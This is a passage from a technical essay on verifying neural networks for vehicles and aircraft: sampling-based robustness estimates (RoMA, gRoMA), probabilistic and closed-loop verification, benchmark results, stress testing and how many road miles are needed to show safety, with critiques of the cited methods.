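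Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test photographs produced a bell curve before the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of them in one experiment, and for 82% of the queries in another that varied ε. Photographs of cats had an average failure probability of 2.9%, nearly five times the figure for trucks. These averages can include only the photographs for which RoMA produced a result, so they are too low if the network is less robust on the others.

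### Into the tail

To show a very small failure probability, an engineer has to rely on the far end of the curve, where there are no data. Suppose 1,000 scores fit a bell curve well and the threshold is six standard deviations above their mean. The curve then gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, but the largest of 1,000 normally distributed values is usually little more than three standard deviations above the mean.

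Suppose that one alteration in ten thousand affects the network differently and produces a confident wrong answer. There is a 90% chance that the 1,000 samples include no such alteration, in which case RoMA would report 10⁻⁹ when the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴. Without the curve, 1,000 samples with no failures show only that the probability is below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The rest of the claim assumes that the curve keeps its shape. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

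Passing the normality test means only that the sample contained no strong evidence against a bell curve, so Levy and Katz go too far when they argue that the test makes the scores sound. The fit can never be exact, because a bell curve has no upper limit and a confidence score cannot exceed 1. Even if the fit were exact, 1,000 samples would leave some uncertainty about the mean and the standard deviation. At six standard deviations, that uncertainty gives a 95% range for the failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

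In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) applied RoMA to two versions of a language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, changing single letters to simulate typing errors. The scores failed the test for a bell curve, even after the transformation. From a sample of 500 sentences, they still estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%. Trying every possible single-letter change in all 1,821 sentences gave true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The estimates were good, but about one change in eighteen caused an error, and simply counting errors in a few thousand samples measures failures that common just as well.

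### The comparison with exact counting

For small networks, a program can calculate the violation rate exactly by running a verifier repeatedly. The method in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) starts with the whole input region and uses the verifier to check whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If the region contains both kinds of input, the program cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, meaning that every input in it violates the property. The violation rate is the total size of the unsafe pieces divided by the size of the whole region. Marzari and colleagues proved that calculating this rate is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT puzzle, whereas ordinary verification is like finding just one.

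Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with this method. On six small artificial networks, the results differed by no more than one percentage point. RoMA took about eight minutes per network. The exact count took between three and a half minutes and just over an hour, and it was faster than RoMA on two of the networks. On five ACAS Xu networks with property 2, RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes, but the exact count had not finished on any of them after 24 hours. Levy and Perl write as though the agreement to within 1% included ACAS Xu, but there was no exact figure for those networks to compare with.

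Marzari and colleagues also developed a faster, randomised version of their count. It repeatedly splits the region into halves with about the same number of known violations and picks one at random, until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. It then counts the violations in that piece and scales the result up. After 350 repetitions, which took about four hours per ACAS Xu network, each limit it gives is correct with a probability of at least 99%. The table compares these limits with RoMA's estimates.

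| ACAS Xu network | Violation rate by RoMA | Range found by Marzari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.82% | 0.45% to 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.76% | 1.23% to 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 1.04% | 0.74% to 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.91% | 1.67% to 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.79% | 2.35% to 5.22% |

All five estimates lie within the ranges, so RoMA appears to work for failures of this frequency. But the violation rates in these comparisons run from about 1% to 95%, so the comparisons support the middle of the curve and don't test its tail. A tester could estimate such rates to within one percentage point 95% of the time, without a curve, by running the network on 10,000 random inputs and counting the violations. An error of that size is a hundred times larger than the total failure probability that Durand and colleagues allow their runway detector.

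### gRoMA: from one image to a category

RoMA's score applies to a single image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category by running RoMA on a sample of images and averaging the scores. They used 100 images for each CIFAR-10 category, and for aircraft they used only pictures of the Airbus A320. The averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aircraft. They allowed an error of five percentage points, so the result for ships is compatible with a failure rate above 5%.

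They used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the probability of a larger error and got less than 0.16% for every category. With 100 images and scores between 0 and 1, however, the inequality gives

exp(−2 × 100 × 0.05²) = 0.61

With 100 images, the inequality cannot rule out a 61% chance that the average is more than five points too high. Levy and colleagues got the much smaller figures by replacing the range of possible scores with five standard deviations on either side of the mean. But the inequality requires limits that no score can fall outside, and the spread of 100 observed scores cannot establish those limits. With the full range, 95% confidence would have required about 600 images.

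gRoMA also skips every image that the network misclassifies before any alteration. This network had a test accuracy of 93.7%, so it was wrong on 6.3% of ordinary test images, and none of those errors lowers the robustness score. A pedestrian detector could miss one pedestrian in sixteen and still score above 99%.

### A certificate with a published limit

Levy and Perl use gRoMA as the sampled test in their scheme for regulators. A system would pass if the upper bound on its failure rate did not exceed the authority's published limit. The input domain here is the range of changes to an input that the system must withstand.

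They argue that engineers cannot derive an acceptable failure rate from the technology. They compare the rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate for the sake of mobility. Publishing the rate in advance opens this judgement to challenge and prevents a developer from choosing one to suit the product. An outside laboratory could repeat the test without seeing the weights, and the developer would have to repeat it after each significant update. An authority could get the same advantages by using this procedure with a statistical test other than RoMA.

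If the scores do not follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl offer two options. The developer can test every input, which is possible only for very small domains, or narrow the domain until the scores fit the curve and state which conditions the certificate excludes. But a car will still meet the excluded conditions, and these may well be the ones in which the network behaves most irregularly, because they were excluded to make the scores fit.

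Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a camera network for automatic emergency braking. They take over the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among three kinds of disturbance: glare, a scratched or dirty lens, and electronic noise in the sensor. Each disturbance i has a weight wᵢ for how often the car meets it, and the weighted failure probabilities must stay within the limit:

w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ ≤ 10⁻⁹

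Noise is always present, so its weight is 1. Levy and Perl give no numbers for the other two weights. If, for example, glare affected 10% of driving time and lens damage 0.1%, the regulator could allow failure probabilities of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under glare, 3 × 10⁻⁷ with a damaged lens and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise. The weighted sum would be 10⁻⁹.

Levy and Perl only describe a design for this example, and report no images, trained braking network or measured failure rate. They suggest 99% confidence and Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. They concede that the inequality is conservative and could force developers to abandon safe models, but at this limit no model could pass. The counting formula would reduce this to 4.6 billion independent pictures of pedestrians, which is still too many to collect.

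The units do not match either. Levy and Perl directly compare the limit, which is per hour of driving, with gRoMA's probability per altered image. A camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every picture counted separately, the limit for each would be about 10⁻¹⁴. The proper conversion depends on how often a pedestrian is in view and how many consecutive pictures the network must misclassify before the car fails to brake. The procedure also starts from correctly classified images, so it leaves out pedestrians whom the network misses in unaltered images.

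### Making rare failures common

Engineers who work on bridges, power grids and communication networks face the same problem and have developed ways to estimate small probabilities without billions of samples.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the change. If f(x) is the real probability density at input x and g(x) is the density used for sampling, a failure at x counts as f(x)/g(x) instead of 1.

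For example, suppose a sensor error follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if the error exceeds 6. The failure probability is about 10⁻⁹, so 10,000 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no failures. If the tester moves the centre of the bell curve to 6, about half of the samples are failures. A failure at exactly 6 counts as e⁻¹⁸ of a failure, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and larger errors count for less. With 10,000 samples, the estimate's standard error is less than 3% of the true value.

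This works only if the tester knows where the failures are. If the system also failed for errors below −5, the true failure probability would be nearly 300 times higher. The shifted samples would practically never reach that region, so the estimate would stay at 10⁻⁹ and nothing in the data would look wrong. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) compares methods that adjust the sampling distribution as they go. In a test problem with two inputs and three separate failure regions, one method missed the third region and gave a clearly biased result. The paper proposes using a distribution with heavier tails, which sends more samples to distant regions. A camera image has thousands of inputs, so there are far more places where a failure region could be missed.

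Multilevel splitting suits failures that develop gradually. A simulated car might pass within ten metres of a pedestrian, then within five, then within two, before it hits anyone. The tester treats these distances as levels and estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next:

P(collision) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(collision | last level)

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the procedure for communication networks. Whenever a simulation reaches a new level, the program saves its state and later restarts many copies from there, each with new random events. Nine steps with a probability of one in ten each multiply to 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per step, the tester needs 9,000 runs instead of billions, and under ideal conditions the standard error is just under 30% of the true value. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient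 Networks* (2026) describes an adaptive version in which the levels need not be fixed in advance. The program keeps a set fraction of the runs, those that came closest to failure, and derives the next level from them.

Splitting depends on a good measure of how close a run is to failure. If a detector stops detecting a pedestrian only at the last moment, distance to the pedestrian is a poor guide to which runs are worth continuing.

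### Bounds without sampling error

Sampling always leaves some chance that the stated bound is wrong. Probabilistic verification removes it by combining the methods of exact verification with a known input distribution. The network from the previous section,

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

peaks at x = 0.5, where y is 0.5. If y must not exceed 0.4, it fails for x between 0.4 and 0.6. With x equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the failure probability is 10%.

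A verifier can bound this figure by repeatedly halving the input range and trying to prove each piece entirely safe or entirely unsafe. Once the undecided pieces are one sixteenth wide, it has proved that every x from 0.4375 to 0.5625 fails and that every x below 0.375 or above 0.625 is safe. The unsafe part has a probability of 6.25%, and the two undecided pieces together have another 6.25%, so the failure probability lies between 6.25% and 12.5%. Further halving tightens these bounds.

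*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) does this for real networks, always splitting the undecided pieces with the highest probability. On an earlier ACAS Xu robustness study, its program took 21 seconds on average, while the previous tool took 33 minutes. The program does not account for rounding errors, so strictly speaking the guarantee holds only for exact arithmetic.

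In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples to guess where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies, and divide the input space along it. A verifier then checks each piece, so a bad guess slows the method but does not invalidate its upper and lower bounds on the probability of a safe answer. They tested nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs on a variant of property 2 under which the network must not choose "clear of conflict". The runs took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes, and the bounds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart. On controllers for landing a rocket, which have nine inputs instead of five, the gap was between 8 and 65 points.

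In the best of the ACAS Xu cases, the probability of a safe answer was at least 98.47%, so the failure probability was at most about 1.5%. That upper bound is still 150 times the limit for the runway detector. The true rate may be much lower, but the undecided pieces prevent a tighter bound.

Dividing the input space becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split the ReLU units into their on and off cases instead. They added small, normally distributed noise to each input and asked whether the network would still meet the requirement with at least 95% probability. The table shows the share of queries that each method settled within two minutes. Where they tried two versions of their own method, the table shows the better one.

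| Benchmark | Number of inputs | Splitting the inputs (Boetius and colleagues) | Splitting the units (Wang and Tsiotras) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 400 to 800 | 94% | 97% |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting the units clearly helps with images. To save time, however, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities of the individual cases by sampling, so their answers are not certain, though the confidence level is above 99.99% for nearly all problems. The 95% requirement is also modest, since a network that fails on one input in twenty-one would meet it.

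### One network, many failure rates

A network's failure probability depends on the distribution of its inputs. The small network above fails for x between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever the distribution. If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the failure probability is about 3 in 100,000, which would satisfy the limit for the runway detector. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the probability is about 2%. Doubling the spread of the inputs makes the same network fail nearly 700 times more often.

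Levy and colleagues tested language models that show a milder version of this effect. When they replaced words with others of similar meaning, the better model kept its answer in 97.2% of cases, compared with 94.6% for typing errors. Neither figure measures the model's robustness in general, just as a failure rate from sunny motorways does not apply to the same car in a snowy town.

Engineers rarely know the distribution exactly, and a bound that is certain for one distribution may be false for a slightly different one. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) proposes a method that starts from a set of possible distributions and gives bounds that hold for all of them. For the small network, if an engineer knew only that the standard deviation lay between 0.1 and 0.2, the failure probability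 could be anywhere from 0.003% to 2%.

Their method also allows for uncertainty about how the inputs depend on one another. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million cases. If the same fog causes both to fail, they can fail together once in a thousand cases. Measuring each sensor separately cannot show whether their failures are independent.

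### Rare but easy to find

Counterexamples can be easy to find even when the failure probability is correct and extremely small. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the small network fails with a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, but a single test at x = 0.5 shows a failure.

With many inputs, the contrast becomes extreme. Take a simple detector that adds up the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, each multiplied by either +1 or −1, and let every number change by up to ε. If all the changes push in the same direction, the total moves by 3,072ε. Random changes mostly cancel out. Suppose the detector gives a wrong answer when its total rises by half the maximum, 1,536ε. After rescaling each contribution to lie between 0 and 1, this corresponds to t = 0.25 in Hoeffding's inequality, so the probability of failure is at most

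exp(−2 × 3,072 × 0.25²) = e⁻³⁸⁴

This is less than 10⁻¹⁶⁶, so no sampling test would ever find such a failure. But someone who knows the signs can produce it immediately by raising the inputs with a plus sign and lowering those with a minus sign. Real networks are more complicated, but attack programs exploit them similarly, by computing which small changes push the output in the wrong direction.

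Levy and Katz argue that aircraft are more likely to meet random disturbances than deliberate ones, and the failure probability is the relevant figure for sensor noise or a scratched lens. But a low failure probability does not rule out failure when someone alters a road sign to mislead cars, and Levy and Perl exclude such attacks from their certificate.

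## Does a checked network make a safe vehicle?

The ACAS Xu proofs cover single advisories, but in flight each advisory changes the network's next input, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the 45 networks in closed loop and found encounters in which following every advisory brought the drone within 500 feet of the intruder at the same altitude. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. In one encounter, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network's advisories turned it back.

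### Errors that build up and errors that cancel

Two steering networks can get the same score on a test of separate images even if one drives well and the other leaves its lane, because the test doesn't measure how errors add up over time. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, and a steering error makes it turn by an unwanted 1 degree per second. The car is 9 centimetres off course after one second and 1.4 metres off after four, because its heading keeps getting worse. If the error has the same size but changes sides every fifth of a second, the car is only 7 centimetres off after four seconds.

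A controller can also correct its own drift if the network responds correctly to the view from the wrong position. Networks trained to copy human drivers have seen few such views. Their errors compound once the car leaves the positions where a human would have driven it (*LaWanle*, 2026).

Scores on recorded drives can mislead. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares these scores with performance in a simulator for eight driving methods. The usual measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had a correlation of −0.36 with the simulator's driving score, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few methods. A score that also rates collisions and progress along the route had a correlation of 0.90, but it still ranked some methods in the wrong order.

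### Following the loop

Reachability analysis extends proof from a single output to a whole drive or flight. It works in five steps:

1. Choose a start set, such as all positions within a metre of the lane centre and all headings within 2 degrees.
2. Calculate limits on the network's output for every state in the set, using bound propagation.
3. Apply the vehicle's equations of motion to every state and every output within those limits. The result is a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in one step later.
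4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states, such as those outside the lane.
5. Take the new set as the start set and repeat until the chosen time is up.

If no set overlaps the unsafe states, the vehicle is safe throughout that time from every starting state. If one does overlap, the danger may be real or the sets may be too large.

The computed sets tend to be too large because any excess in one step's estimate carries into the next. Say a car is x metres from the lane centre, and the network moves it by u = −0.5x at each step. The distance halves every time, so a starting range of −1 to 1 shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5 after one step. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between x and u, so it gives x + u a range of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range extends 58 metres on either side, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

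The remedies are the same as for a single network. Tracking how u depends on x gives the exact answer here, since x − 0.5x is 0.5x. If the verifier splits the start set into pieces 0.1 metres wide, even interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.55 to 0.55 after one step. Verifiers combine both remedies, and the computation needed grows with the number of pieces and steps.

The equations of motion have to be right, and the analysis must include limits on wind, sensor errors and other people's behaviour. The proof does not cover gusts stronger than the wind limit.

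### Working back from the collision

Bak and Tran worked backward from all possible near-collisions, which they divided into about 1.27 million groups according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the altitude gap was closing. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the states in which the network would have given the advisory that led to the near-collision. They repeated these steps, going back one second each time. If no earlier states remain, the near-collision cannot happen. If the states go back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, they describe a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.

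Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network, to keep the number of states finite. Their method only has to run the network, not calculate bounds on its output, so the network's size and design hardly matter. The first counterexample usually appeared within a minute. When they replayed counterexamples without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe, and the proof took 32 minutes. The system was still unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof covers the system with rounding, so engineers would have to build the rounding into the aircraft to rely on the proof.

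Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. For encounters with a closing altitude gap, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions. In a hundred such batches, the drone never flew faster than 343 feet per second in a near-collision, whereas the backward search had found one at 964. A system can therefore have a low average rate of near-collisions in simulation, like the one Julian and colleagues reported for these networks, and still cause some itself.

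### What the 2026 competition verified

Closed-loop verifiers have their own annual comparison, part of the ARCH workshop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on twelve benchmarks. The table shows selected results for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, reported results on only five benchmarks.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
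|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | Proved in 3.2 s | Proved in 2.9 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor drone climbs to a set height and stays there | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 58 min | No answer |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | Proved in 7 min | Proved in 2 min | No answer |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, training for robustness | Proved in 2.3 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 7.6 s |
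| Aeroplane keeps its position and angles within limits | Refuted in 6.8 s | Refuted in 6.1 s | Refuted in 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | No answer | Not reported | No answer |
| Cart balances a pole | Proved for a smaller start set | No answer | Not reported |

In the car benchmark, a car is 79 to 100 metres behind another when the car in front starts to brake. The proof covers only the next five seconds. In the drone benchmark, the drone starts within 0.4 metres of a given point, with a speed of up to 0.4 metres per second in each direction. CROWN-Reach had to split this set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only with a set one hundredth as wide.

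One of the two robot controllers was trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other, which was trained the ordinary way. The pole-balancing cart is difficult to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds. A proof has to cover 500 steps, and the bounds on the cart's possible states get looser at each one.

In VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance benchmark, the safety verdict can depend on how the pilot is assumed to respond. A pilot is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below and receives advice to climb or descend. The verification tools CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that an aircraft with an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second avoids a near-collision for ten seconds, even if the pilot always picks the worst acceleration that the advice permits. At 25.5 feet per second, they found near-collisions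 even when the pilot picks the middle of the permitted range. At 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft avoids a near-collision if the pilot picks the middle acceleration, but not if the pilot picks the worst.

Assumptions about timing also affect the results. In the benchmarks, networks act at fixed intervals, but immrax treats them as acting continuously. For a simple pendulum, immrax found a violation where the other three tools proved there was none.

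None of the networks has more than about a thousand units or twelve inputs, and none uses a camera. The benchmarks were the same as in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), which compared five tools. Some tools have become faster since then, but the list of solved problems has hardly changed.

### A steering network between its test conditions

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, wanted to verify much larger networks that steer a car by camera. They bounded the steering error at fixed points along the road instead of following the loop step by step, and used a formula to judge whether such an error would take the car out of its lane.

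All the driving took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The two routes were a highway loop and a lap of an arterial (a main city road) with tighter corners. A simulated Tesla Model 3 drove at a constant 20 miles per hour, and the network controlled only the steering, which it set five times a second. For each route, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear conditions and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU units, and the arterial networks had 50,944 and 101,888.

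To describe a disturbance, they rendered two images from exactly the same camera position, one clear and one in, say, fog. They then blended the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1

The single number s sets how much fog the image has, from none at 0 to the full amount at 1. The verifier has to cover a range of one number instead of thousands of independent pixels, which is why it could handle networks of this size.

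### From lane width to steering limit

The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has this much room on each side:

(3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m

A constant steering error Δδ makes a car with speed v and wheelbase L turn at an unwanted rate of vΔδ/L. The heading error grows in proportion to time, and the sideways speed is v times the heading error. Over T seconds, the car moves sideways by

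y = v²T²Δδ/(2L)

The speed is 8.94 metres per second, the wheelbase is 3.005 metres, and T is 1.85 seconds. Setting y to 0.668 metres gives a limit of 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.

T is how long a steering error lasts before the network corrects it or the car leaves its lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose the value of T that matched the point at which laps on the highway began to fail, rather than measuring it directly. They then used the same value on the arterial.

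The formula describes a lasting error, so they compared the limit with the average steering change over the whole lap. They had first used the change on the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly, since brief errors in opposite directions cancel out.

On the arterial, Ghalan and colleagues used 133 camera positions and let the strength s take a different value at each. Even ten values per position would make 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier can treat each position separately instead of trying every combination, because the largest possible average is the average of the largest values at each position. They divided the range of s into 16 intervals at each position, so 2,128 bounds covered every combination. This took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving one test case.

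### Bounds against driven laps

They drove three laps for each network and condition, with the disturbance at full strength. The table compares these laps with the bounds and leaves out clear conditions, for which the steering change is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, bound within limit | Left lane, bound over limit | Left lane, bound over limit |
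| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, bound within limit | Stayed in lane, bound within limit | Stayed in lane, bound within limit |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, bound over limit | Left lane, bound over limit | Left lane, bound over limit |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, bound over limit | Stayed in lane, bound over limit | Stayed in lane, bound within limit |

The bounds agree with the laps in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, the average went over the limit only when the strength of the fog or darkness changed from one position to the next, and CARLA does not produce such changes.

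For the arterial network trained on clear images, the average steering change was 0.69 of the limit in full fog but 1.01 at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at a strength of 0.60. A check at full strength alone would have passed both cases. Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap. But the laps were at full strength, where the steering change was within the limit. The car therefore failed under conditions that were safe according to the formula. The bound's result was correct, but it came from intermediate strengths at which nobody drove the car.

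One likely reason is the averaging. The camera positions are 1.6 seconds apart. An error of twice the limit at two neighbouring positions could take the car out of its lane, yet it would add only 3% of the limit to an average over 133 positions. The limit also assigns the whole width of the lane to errors caused by the disturbance, leaving no room for the errors the car makes in clear conditions. With the arterial network trained on all conditions, the car was up to 0.40 metres off centre in clear weather. In low sun it used the entire 0.668 metres, and the network still passed the bound check.

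The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because the highway laps determined T. Those verdicts hold across a range of T values, with the largest 1.7 times the smallest. But the limit is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so with the same T it would be only 0.21 degrees at 40 miles per hour.

The blended images are also open to doubt, because a picture halfway between day and night is not a picture of dusk. Ghalan and colleagues had abandoned a mathematical fog model that reproduced CARLA's fog quite well, because the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the rendered fog. They did not test whether the blends have the same fault.

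### Putting an image generator in the loop

Full reachability analysis with a camera requires a description of what the camera sees from every position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a second neural network for this. Their example was a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its wing. The controlling network estimates the distance from the centreline, p, in metres and the heading error, θ, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle:

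φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

They trained the image generator on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, using a method in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from the originals. The generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers that stand for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is in view, and outputs an image that goes straight into the controlling network. Together, the generator and controller form one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which ordinary verifiers can handle.

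Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell they calculated the smallest and largest steering angle and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the error is within 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. They could not determine what happens when the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outwards, where it may have no room to turn.

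The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The training pictures came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the other simplifications: colour images of 200 by 360 pixels became grey images of 8 by 16, and a smaller network replaced the original generator. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how far each training picture was from the closest image the generator could make. This can reveal training pictures that the generator imitates poorly, but not conditions that none of those pictures show.

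In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied the approach to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With a generator of greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The analysis took 1,043 hours of graphics processor time for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

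Most of the collisions are unavoidable. The simulated car can slow down by at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so in about 32% of the area covered by the cells, no controller could stop it in time.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues built a generator with extra inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting. This lets an engineer say which conditions a proof covers, which was not possible with the unlabelled numbers in the taxiing study. After 550 hours, Akinwande's team had settled more than 80% of the cells and had not yet analysed most of the rest. They also trained the generator on simulated images, and they acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that it matches a real camera.

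### Searching for the likeliest failure

When a system is too complex for proof, engineers can search a simulator for failures. Almost any vehicle can crash if everything goes against it, so a useful search looks for failures that are likely to happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program chooses the disturbances, such as the pilots' manoeuvres, and receives

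- a fixed reward if the simulation ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft if it does not
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability at every step

The penalty guides the search towards near misses and then collisions. The sum of the logarithms of probabilities is the logarithm of their product, so the program ranks the most probable sequence highest among the failures it finds.

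Lee and colleagues used a search program to look for near-collisions in simulations with prototypes of the ACAS X version for large aircraft. The prototypes were not neural networks, but the method also works for networks because it doesn't use the system's internals. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft situations. The starting situations were already dangerous and the program picked disturbances to make them worse, so the search results are not failure rates.

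Several near-collisions happened because the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. By the time the pilot began to climb, the aircraft was below the intruder, so climbing took it towards the intruder. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received an instruction to climb, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault, which arises because the aircraft coordinate in pairs.

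Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 situations for cases in which ACAS X fails and the existing collision alarm does not. They found 28 such cases, compared with 39 in which only the existing alarm failed. This agrees with other studies that found ACAS X safer overall, and the 28 cases give the developers specific weaknesses to examine.

Adaptive stress testing requires a simulator and a believable probability for every disturbance. Lee and colleagues based the pilots' behaviour on a statistical model of radar data. Their simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues expect sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft to be even rarer than their model implies. If the search finds no failure, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed one.

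### From the simulator to the road

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) found sequences of small image disturbances that made the taxiing network steer the aircraft off the runway. A year later, Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that the same network keeps the aircraft on the runway, but their proof covered only clean images from the generator, so the two results do not contradict each other. Anyone who relies on the proof needs to know whether the real camera will produce clean or disturbed images.

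Simulated pictures can also make a network seem better than it is. *LaWanle* warns that driving networks can adapt to CARLA's game-engine graphics and small number of scripted scenes, and so do well there for reasons that do not apply on a road. Some newer tests reconstruct scenes from recordings of real drives and render the view from wherever the network has steered the car. This makes the pictures more realistic, but the recordings still limit which streets and situations the test includes.

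A failure found in a simulator is easier to check on the real vehicle than a proof that the network never fails in the simulator. Engineers can recreate the failure on a test track and see whether the vehicle fails too. Akinwande and colleagues cite robot experiments in which failures found in a learned model also occurred on the real machine. With a proof, there is no single situation to recreate. Engineers can compare the simulator's equations and images with measurements from the vehicle, but only for the conditions they thought to measure. For other conditions, they need either a further safeguard, such as a runtime monitor that can override the network, or evidence from real driving.

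## How much can miles on public roads show?

Testing on public roads needs no model of the camera, the weather or other people. But serious accidents are rare, so it takes many miles to measure how often they happen. In 2013, 1.09 people died in US road crashes for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the zero-failure formula to calculate that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

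A real fleet will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out two harder cases.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
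| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

For the last row, let H be the human rate and λ the true rate of the self-driving cars. The number of miles is

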